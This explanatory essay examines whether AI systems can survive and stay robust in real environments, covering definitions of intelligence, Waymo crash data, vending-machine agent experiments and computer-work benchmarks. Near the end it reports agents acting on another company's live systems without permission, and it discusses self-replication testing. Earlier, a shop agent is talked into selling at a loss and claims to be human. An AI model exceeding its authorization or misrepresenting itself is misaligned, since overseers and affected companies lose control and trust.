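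The dispute is about general ability and doesn't resolve the problem of robustness. KataGo loses to the adversary whether its intelligence is fake or merely unfamiliar. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, robustness is even harder to check, because people can't use their own mistakes to guess where a machine will fail. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo and studying its games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the weakness that their adversary found.

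## What it means to survive in a real environment

After losing to an adversary, KataGo could play another game because people kept its computer running. A robot on a mountainside lacks that protection, and one bad step may end its work. Researchers disagree about what surviving in such an environment involves and whether a machine that survives is therefore intelligent.

### Staying within limits

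Some quantities in an animal's body, such as its temperature and blood sugar, have to stay within limits or the animal dies. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called these essential variables and counted behaviour as adaptive if it kept them within their limits. By this standard, a lizard that moves off a hot rock into the shade is adapting, and so is a person who puts on a coat.

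Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. It had four connected units, each with a needle that responded to the others. If a needle left its permitted range, a switch kept giving that unit new random settings until the needle stayed in range. The homeostat could recover this way even after Ashby reversed one of its connections.

The criterion applies to any machine once someone has chosen the variables. For a robot, these might be battery charge, motor temperature and tilt. But a calculator left in a drawer meets the criterion for years, and a robot could meet it by parking permanently next to a charger.

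### Brooks's creatures

In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks set four requirements for what he called a creature. It must respond suitably, and in time, to changes around it. If the world changes slightly, its abilities should decline gradually instead of collapsing. It should have several goals and switch between them as circumstances change. It should also have some purpose beyond keeping itself charged. Brooks wanted his robots to run for long periods on their own, in places that had not been built for robots.

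An office is one such world. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm then withdrew. Herbert therefore also took cans that people handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Brooks's group was also building a six-legged robot, Attila, to walk for about 30 minutes on its batteries and then recharge from sunlight for about four and a half hours, without anybody plugging it in.

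Audiences often told Brooks that his methods could never achieve some task he hadn't mentioned. He replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains, and that it is equally unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a good defence of studying elephant intelligence, but it doesn't show that building a robot with an elephant's abilities would be progress towards building one that can play chess.

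Brooks based his argument on the history of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He concluded that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to stay alive and reproduce. Mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his, so he rejected the rival explanation that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, which would have meant that AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the earlier stages.

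Language models have since learned to solve hard mathematics problems without moving or sensing anything, so a machine doesn't need a body before it can solve them. But the models learned from text written by people with bodies, so a weaker version of Brooks's claim could still be true.

Brooks acknowledged that traditional researchers and his own group were both relying on hope. The traditional researchers had sophisticated reasoning in very simple domains and hoped to make it robust later, while his group had simple behaviour that worked in noisy, complicated places and hoped to make it sophisticated. Both groups were extrapolating, as people did from chess.

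A real environment needn't be physical. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes studying complete agents in operating systems and databases. Like offices, these systems exist for other people's purposes, but experiments in them are cheaper and avoid problems with cameras and wheels that may have little to do with intelligence.

### Success across all environments

Brooks built each robot for one kind of place. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, instead turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a sum over an infinite number of environments:

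Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent, as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, as a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
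| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |

The environment determines what earns a reward, so the agent's goal is part of the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so a single simple environment counts for much more than a single complex one. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, even though a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and predicts 58.

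Here is an invented example with only three environments:

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist's total is about 0.001, while the generalist's is about 0.078, roughly 80 times as high, even though the specialist is perfect at the hardest task. Deep Blue scores very low for the same reason. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation, because that program can learn something in almost any environment. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

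Legg and Hutter set out to measure intelligence, not survival. They note that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No", so an intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by the 13th note. But the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent choice, because it was the best one given what the player knew.

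Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing an agent in randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) works on turning the definition into a practical test.

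The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are a problem for measuring survival because real places are complicated. If a harbour takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple game, its weight is 2^1000 times smaller, so a robot boat could sink there on its first day with almost no effect on its score.

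### Acting before the deadline

Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't account for how long an agent takes to think. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment stays the same until the agent acts, however long that takes.

The AI researcher Pei Wang put such limits into his definition of intelligence. In a 1995 passage that Legg and Hutter quote, he requires an agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang's system has fixed computing power, may face a new problem on any subject at any moment, and has to answer in time. A calculator doesn't face these conditions, because it has a complete procedure for every sum it accepts. A chess engine is short of time but knows all the rules, while a robot crossing a busy road is short of both time and knowledge.

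Legg and Hutter object that the extra condition about limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real machine has limited resources, there is no need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They also argue that a rat with human-level reasoning would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

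This argument is persuasive about intelligence but less so about survival. Speed is part of success in a real environment, because a correct decision about a falling rock is useless once the rock has landed. A measure of survival therefore needs to include Wang's deadlines, even if a definition of intelligence doesn't.

### The Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, tie intelligence to survival more directly. They imagine the members of a species lining up outside a room. Each one goes in and answers a critical question. Any member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member answers correctly. The number of members lost before the first correct answer, X, measures the species' intelligence at that task, with a lower X meaning higher intelligence.

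Because X varies from question to question, the researchers use its mean and variance, a measure of how spread out the values are. They call a system Limited if both are infinite, Capable if the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and Autonomous if both are finite. An Autonomous system can reliably find answers by itself, so it could also train itself on them without a teacher.

Whether the mean and variance are finite depends on how quickly long runs of failure become rare. Suppose that a system always fails at least once, and that the chance of x or more failures is:

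P(X ≥ x) = 1 ÷ x^a

The mean of X is the sum of these chances for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This sum is finite if a is greater than 1, but if a is 1, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. The variance is finite only if a is greater than 2, because it depends on the square of X, which gives long runs more influence.

| Exponent a | Chance of 100 or more failures | Mean | Variance | Level |
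|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Infinite | Infinite | Limited |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | Infinite | Capable |
| 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 2.1 | Autonomous |

Zhan and colleagues put the boundaries at 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the chance of exactly x failures, whose exponent is one higher. Their results below use their scale.

The tests began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners often use to try out methods. The simplest of three classifiers was at the Limited level, a basic neural network was at the Capable level, and a network designed for images came close to the Autonomous level. On harder tasks, nearly every system was Limited. Models that search for a picture matching a description had exponents of about 1.7 or below, and recommendation systems for products and films had exponents below 1. Language models with up to about 70 billion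 parameters approached the Capable level at coding, but they were Limited at answering factual questions and at writing in every subject and language tested.

Zhan and colleagues counted how many possible answers each model ranked above a reference answer, rather than having these systems make repeated attempts. For writing, the reference was the next word in a text by a person, so a model that ranked "large" above the writer's "big" was counted as failing at least once. They assume that this count is proportional to the number of failures before the first acceptable answer, and say they haven't yet verified this.

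The test method probably explains the odd finding that language models were worse at primary-school arithmetic than at competition mathematics. The models had to give the final number straight after each school question, but for the competition problems they only had to predict each word of a written solution from the words before it.

The infinities are also less alarming than they sound. MNIST has only ten digits, so a blind guesser that never repeats itself fails at most nine times on each image. Zhan and colleagues accept that real lists of answers are finite, and treat a failure count as infinite when it approaches the number of failures expected from trying every answer. But a system can be Limited and still do far better than that. If a is 1 in the formula above and the list has 150,000 words, the mean is about 12.5 failures, while blind guessing would average about 75,000. It is therefore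 hard to accept the claim that Limited systems perform about as badly as blind enumeration.

The levels can also rank systems in the wrong order for environments where a single failure can be fatal. A system that succeeds on its first try in 999 cases out of 1,000 is Limited if very long runs of failure are common enough in the remaining 0.1% of cases. A system that always fails exactly 1,000 times before succeeding is Autonomous, because its number of failures has a finite mean and zero variance. The species in the queue can survive the loss of 1,000 members, but a robot usually can't survive one fall off a cliff.

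The game is more useful for judging whether a system can learn by trial and error, since a failure in training uses only computing time. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning worked for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and coding because models were already approaching the Capable level in those fields. This fits DeepSeek's training method, which only works if some of the model's attempts are right.

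### A model with 10^26 parameters

Zhan and colleagues also estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach the Autonomous level. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and fitted an exponent to each model's failure counts between 10 and 100. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the exponent rose with model size in a roughly straight line. They extended this line to the size at which the exponent would reach 3.

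The answer was about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and about 10^26 for predicting general English text from the internet. Just holding the larger model in memory would take 5 × 10^15 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about 40 million times Apple's market value in February 2025. If affordable model size started at a trillion parameters and doubled every 18 months, it would reach 10^26 in about 70 years.

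The measured models cover a 144-fold range of sizes, or a little over two factors of ten. The projection for general text extends another 15 factors of ten, about seven times the range of the data. Over that distance, a small error in the slope makes a large difference. If a model with 10^11 parameters has an exponent of 1.5, and the exponent rises by 5% with each tenfold increase in size, it reaches 3 after 14.2 increases, at about 10^25 parameters. If the exponent rises by 6% instead, it reaches 3 after 11.9 increases, and the required model is about 200 times smaller.

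The measurements suggest that the line could be wrong in either direction. On several tasks the largest models already fell below it, which would make the true requirement even bigger. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their straight line optimistic. But they found that newer models tended to do better than older ones, and a line based on size alone can't predict improvements in method. R1-Zero, for example, became far better at competition mathematics during training without adding parameters. The projection is better read as an argument that size alone won't be enough than as a forecast of when machines will become autonomous.

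The researchers argue that the difficulty arises because small changes to a human task can require a completely different answer. In law, for example, a slight difference in what somebody did may separate murder from self-defence. They compare this to a sandpile, in which one more grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, and the models' failure counts roughly follow one too. From this the researchers infer that the models rely on memorizing and exploring instead of understanding. Many unrelated processes produce power laws, so the resemblance is weak evidence for that conclusion.

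### A bacterium, a calculator, a person and a server

Bacteria survive in places that would kill a person, though their range of behaviour is very small. When an antibiotic kills nearly all of a colony, a few mutants may live and multiply, much as a species passes the Survival Game by losing most of its members. The colony can survive this way without any single bacterium working out a solution, so survival is not sufficient for general intelligence, even when it lasts for billions of years in a changing world.

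A calculator may last for decades, but only because its owner keeps it dry and replaces the battery. Left on the mountainside, it could not move out of the rain. It also never has to find sums to do, because its user enters them.

A person in open space without a suit loses consciousness within seconds and soon dies, even though they have general intelligence. Being able to survive in a given place therefore isn't necessary for general intelligence. People can live in orbit for months because others used their intelligence to design spacecraft and keep sending supplies. General intelligence can help people survive in many more places, provided they have the time, materials and help to prepare.

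Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a server with a language model on it, which does nothing if placed in a desert without a power source. They argue that treating this as a lack of general intelligence may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea. People, animals and machines all depend on particular conditions, and a person inside the Earth's crust would do no better than the server in the desert. If somebody connected the server to solar panels, the model would answer questions exactly as it did before, so a lack of ability can't have caused its failure.

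Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument defends the view that the model is generally intelligent. Someone buying a machine for desert work would still be right to reject the server, because they need the whole system to keep working without a power supply.

### What a claim of survival has to state

The same person or machine can survive or fail depending on where it is and who helps it. "This robot can survive outdoors" is therefore too vague to test. A usable claim has to fill in five details, as in this invented example of a delivery robot:

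| Detail | Claim |
|---|---|
| Environment | The pavements of one named town, in whatever weather occurs |
| Period | 90 days, day and night |
| Outside help | Electricity at a depot, but no repairs or remote driving |
| Failure | Injuring anyone, being stuck for over an hour, or delivering less than 95% of parcels |
| Adaptation by others | Thieves may study the robot and change their methods |

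How long a robot must survive matters because small risks accumulate. If the days are independent, a robot with a 99% chance of getting through any one day has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. An afternoon without faults is therefore poor evidence that a robot can last a year.

Outside help is easy to overlook when it works well. If an engineer restarts a robot every night for 90 days, the robot has survived 90 days with help but only one day at a time on its own. That may be acceptable to its owner, who only needs to know how much help to pay for.

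Ashby's essential variables are a good start for defining failure, but the definition must also include Brooks's requirement of a purpose. Otherwise, a robot that never left the depot could pass. Anyone who claims that a system survives must also specify what has to survive, because a colony of bacteria can outlive almost all its members, and an online service can continue while individual copies of its software crash.

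Whether others adapt can matter more than anything else on the list, because an opponent who gains from causing failures will look for an obscure case and repeat it. Ordinary play hardly ever exposed KataGo's weakness, but a trained adversary exploited it in nearly every game. Brooks criticized the habit of testing a system on the most obscure case somebody can think of, which he called "puzzlitis". He argued that such cases rarely occur in practice, and that the extra machinery needed to handle them makes a system less robust overall. This is reasonable advice for a robot that faces only weather and furniture, but bad advice for one that faces an opponent. The robot's 99% chance of surviving each day would then no longer be constant, and its past record would be a poor guide to next week.

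### What survival adds to a test score

Survival can still be evidence of general ability if the conditions are demanding enough. Suppose one machine kept working for a year in each of several very different places, without help and without its builders knowing the places in advance. A special-purpose machine would rarely manage that, so success would be strong evidence of generality, for the same reason that success at a newly invented game would be.

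A test score also leaves out much of what survival requires. In most tests, people supply the questions and the electricity, and a wrong answer to one question doesn't make the next one harder. In a real environment, a robot has to decide which problem to solve next, and after a wrong turn it has to continue from wherever it ends up, perhaps with a low battery.

Two machines with the same score can therefore have very different chances of survival. Suppose each has to make 1,000 decisions and makes the right one 99% of the time. If one in ten of the first machine's mistakes is fatal, it has about a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000 decisions. If the second machine usually notices its mistakes and recovers, so that only one in 1,000 is fatal, its chance is about 99%.

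## How AI systems have fared in real environments

Driverless taxis drive for years among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Their operators in the United States must report crashes, so outsiders can check how well the cars do. Because the taxis are narrow systems, their record helps show whether a machine can be robust without being general.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its cars are at Level 4 on the driving automation scale used by SAE International, an engineering body. They do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive under any conditions, but no such car exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance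 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, is the most careful independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers so far. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with no driver inside. The main difficulty was that operators had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from all the operators and kept the 159 they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

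| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin rate comes from only two crashes. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often, but this hardly affects the overall result. Human drivers covering the same 50 million miles, with the same number in each city, would have had about 192 crashes, so Waymo's 64 is still 67% fewer. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main cause of 54 of those 64 crashes.

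Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but nearly half of its crashed cars had nobody inside. A rough correction is to assume that the empty cars, if occupied, would have had injury crashes as often as the occupied ones did, and to count crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's rate would then still be about two-thirds lower than the human rate.

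The researchers left freeways out of the human figures to match Waymo's, but they could not correct for speed limits on the remaining roads because they had no mileage figures broken down by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that is safer than the average driver could still be less safe than a sober, attentive one.

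Studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that it found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. Another study used insurance claims, which don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that this study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

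Deaths take much longer to study. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes in 50 million miles is very weak evidence that it has fewer of them. Waymo (2026), the company's latest comparison, covers more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, which is enough to be informative about serious injuries and deaths together. It reports 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had. The company estimates the difference at 47 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 50. This is Waymo's own analysis, although regulators collect the crash reports behind it.

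### What the cars can't do alone

All of these miles were on roads that Waymo had prepared for. Its driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and Quartz (2026) reports that they travel only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also decides when to stop the service. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) links to another Claims Journal story, which reports that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods.

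In its June analysis, Waymo presented Atlanta, where it had 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles, as evidence that its safety carries over to a new city. That is good evidence that its cars can handle different roads and traffic. But a low crash rate doesn't show whether a car could have coped with a flood if it stayed parked during it. The suspension counts as a failure if success means carrying passengers every day, whatever the weather.

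Waymo also uses remote assistance, in which people away from the car help it without driving it. It is hard to tell from official crash records how much this matters. Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator for its driverless crashes, while Cruise, a rival that has since closed, entered a remote operator. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal form doesn't distinguish between steering a car remotely and advising it. The crash studies also count miles without a driver on board, but not how often the cars needed help.

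Automated cars also get help from tow trucks. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied 2,450 incidents from every American operator of automated cars. Only the automated car was towed in 791 of them, while the other vehicle needed towing in 159. Jang attributes the gap to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. A person with a broken headlight would often drive home. Damage can't explain the gap, because the automated car was usually standing still when somebody hit it.

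Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Their shares were between about a fifth and a half as large. Jang used a language model to classify the reports, and it matched the official crash type only 74% of the time. But its errors made single-vehicle crashes look more common than they were, so they can't have produced the low share of single-vehicle crashes.

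Driverless taxis can fail even with mapped streets and human helpers. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that October. Cruise never published its full mileage, so outsiders can't compare its crash rate with Waymo's. Waymo's cars have had serious failures too. Federal authorities are investigating a case in which one hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

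Waymo's record nevertheless shows that a narrow system can be robust in a demanding public environment. Its cars cope with cyclists, roadworks and bad drivers in combinations that no engineer could list in advance, though they cannot write an email or play chess.

### An AI shopkeeper

Robustness has been harder to achieve for general-purpose agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They can attempt a much wider range of work than a self-driving taxi can, but they have had difficulty managing a vending machine.

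*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, tests whether an AI agent can run a simulated vending machine business. The agent has to order stock, set prices and keep track of its money. Each of these jobs is very simple, but doing them consistently for a long time is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had some runs that failed. A model might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages, and it rarely recovered.

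The agents seem to have broken down because they acted on a mistaken belief and then based further decisions on it. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the model's context filled up, so the loss of early records does not seem to explain them.

Andon Labs later released a longer test, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and a version called Arena, in which several agents compete, each running one machine, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a more recent benchmark of the same kind. *AutoVend* also warns that a final bank balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded. An agent might forget half its orders and still end the year with a good profit because one product happened to sell well.

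Anthropic and Andon Labs then moved from simulation to a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In a post about the experiment, the programmer Simon Willison lists tools including web search, a way of keeping notes and access to the company's chat system, where employees could ask for products. Claudius had no body, so people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

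Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests quickly, but the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling products well below cost, particularly tungsten cubes. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job, though it thought most of the failures had clear fixes.

The customers made the real shop harder to run than the simulated one. Anthropic's employees enjoyed testing Claudius, and once they discovered that they could persuade it to give way, they could do so again. Some of the losses therefore resemble KataGo's defeats by a trained opponent, although the employees needed only conversation. The shop might have done better with ordinary customers, but this was still a fair test because a shop owner can't choose customers who never haggle or cheat.

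In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business finally became profitable. However, AllMind AI's *Project Vend*, a short summary of this phase, quotes a progress note with revenue of only $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

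The improvement can't be credited to better models alone, because Anthropic also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers, a clearer view of its stock and another AI agent as its manager. Since the model and the tools changed together, the profits don't show how much each contributed. An experimenter could separate their effects by running the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old tools.

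The Decoder reports that the agent still made legal errors and that people could still manipulate it. The shop started making money while customers could still exploit it, which shows that an agent can be profitable without being robust. xskill's *Project Vend*, a repost of Anthropic's article, concludes that such agents are close to running a business but still need considerable human support. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

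### Office work on a computer

Anthropic's shop was a single experiment without a fixed scoring system. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests more systematically whether agents can finish ordinary work on a computer. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim or completing a visa application, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

The expense claim illustrates the difficulty. The agent has to read the company's instructions, find the receipts in an email account, match them with a bank statement and look up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive during the task and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another language model.

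At the test's release in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. METR's time horizons for the best models were already much longer than that, but they come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions.

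The agents failed mostly because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked. Then they often submitted the result without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. The models that XLANG Lab examined spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

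Some mistakes would have caused problems after the task ended. One agent published a project online with a secret access key still in it. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, but downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. The benchmark starts the next task on a fresh computer, but in a real workplace the disk would still be full and a stranger might be using the key.

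### Full marks and partial credit

Companies now often report much higher scores on OSWorld 2.0, but many of these are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint the agent passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and full completion requires passing all of them. Epoch AI uses full completion in its chart for this benchmark.

The share of tasks an agent completes can't be worked out from its partial score. Suppose one agent completes five of ten tasks and passes no checkpoints in the rest, while another passes half of the checkpoints in every task. Both have a partial score of 50%, but the first completes 50% of the tasks and the second completes none. In the published results, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

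Steel.dev, a site that tracks results on such benchmarks, lists these later scores alongside the original one:

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped to create the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with changes to the tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
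| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on an offline subset of the tasks | Not listed | 72.6% |

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra in its announcement of the model. The matching partial scores for Astra and the June result differ by about 18 points, and they come from different sets of tasks. Comparing the 72.6% with the 20.6% from June would overstate the gain as 52 points.

Differences in how companies run the test may matter less than confusing the two kinds of score. Claude Opus 5 has partial scores of 70.6% from Anthropic, 70.2% from a run that OpenAI lists and 68.3% from Snorkel AI. If other models' scores vary as little, the improvement since June is real. The best models still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished, or about two-thirds excluding Anthropic's altered version.

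Which score matters depends on who uses the result. An accountant who plans to check an expense claim anyway may find a three-quarters-finished one useful. Someone who wants the claim submitted overnight needs it finished, and may be worse off with one that looks complete but contains the wrong amount.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on projects of the kind that companies pay freelancers to do remotely. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects. Much stronger models have appeared since then (October 2025), so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline for later tests.

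### Agents on other people's systems

Every agent described so far had permission to operate in its environment, which someone had prepared for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models separately on the skills that an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. In 2026, some agents under test also acted on outside systems without permission. OpenAI later based a test of whether models stay within their authorized targets on one of these incidents, which took place at the AI company Hugging Face.

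These incidents are evidence that agents can be effective outside carefully built tests. Hugging Face's systems were live, and its staff had not set them up to suit a language model.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI agents can keep operating for long periods. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the agents ran on computers that OpenAI supplied and paid for. An agent that had to survive without its developer would need to find and keep its own computing power for months while the owners of the machines tried to remove it.

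A model can also be good at each skill a task requires and still usually fail the whole task. If a task needs five skills in a row, and a model has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the task only about 33% of the time. Even that figure assumes that nobody responds to the first steps. No agent is known to have survived independently for long, but this isn't strong evidence that agents couldn't, because developers normally stop a misbehaving agent as soon as they notice it.

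### How much the setting and the helpers contributed

| Case | Environment | Duration | Human help | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Mapped streets in a few American cities | 220 million miles, spread over a whole fleet | Remote assistance, towing, decisions to suspend service | Stopping where it can't continue |
| Vending-Bench | A simulated business | Long runs, up to a simulated year in version 2 | None during a run | Losing track of orders and not recovering |
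| Project Vend, first phase | A real shop in an office | About a month | Restocking by people | Selling at a loss under persuasion |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A real desktop with copies of websites | Tasks of about 1.6 hours for a person | Answers from a simulated user, a fresh computer for each task | Missing a condition and not checking |
| Hugging Face incident | Another company's live systems | About three days | Computers and electricity from OpenAI | Acting without permission |

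Waymo's low crash rate probably comes mostly from the car itself. Avoiding a cyclist requires a decision within a second or two, and nobody is in the driver's seat to make it. The choice of streets helps, but human drivers in the same cities crash about three times as often. People contribute much more to keeping the taxi service running. They map the streets, collect stranded cars and suspend service during floods. If these people all stopped working, the cars might still crash rarely, but a growing number would be stranded.

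The shop depended on people more obviously, since its shelves would have emptied within days without them. Needing help with restocking doesn't count against Claudius as a manager, because human managers also rely on other people to carry boxes. Anthropic gave more significant help by changing the tools and keeping the business open after it had lost money. Without that support, the shop might never have reached its profitable phase.

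In OSWorld 2.0, no human corrects the agents' mistakes during a task, which is one reason its scores are so much lower than the success rates people often see in daily use. A person working with an agent corrects a wrong figure and may hardly remember doing so. XLANG Lab made the environment easier in other respects, however. It built its own copies of the websites, partly to avoid changing layouts and blocks on automated visitors, both of which agents have to deal with in real work.

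None of these records directly measures how much people contributed. An operator could show this by publishing how often people intervened per thousand miles driven, or per week of running a shop, and what they did. The operator would also have to record the conditions, because interventions would become rarer if the system were only moved to easier streets. If they became rarer while the streets, the customers and the standard of work stayed the same, the system itself would be getting better at surviving.
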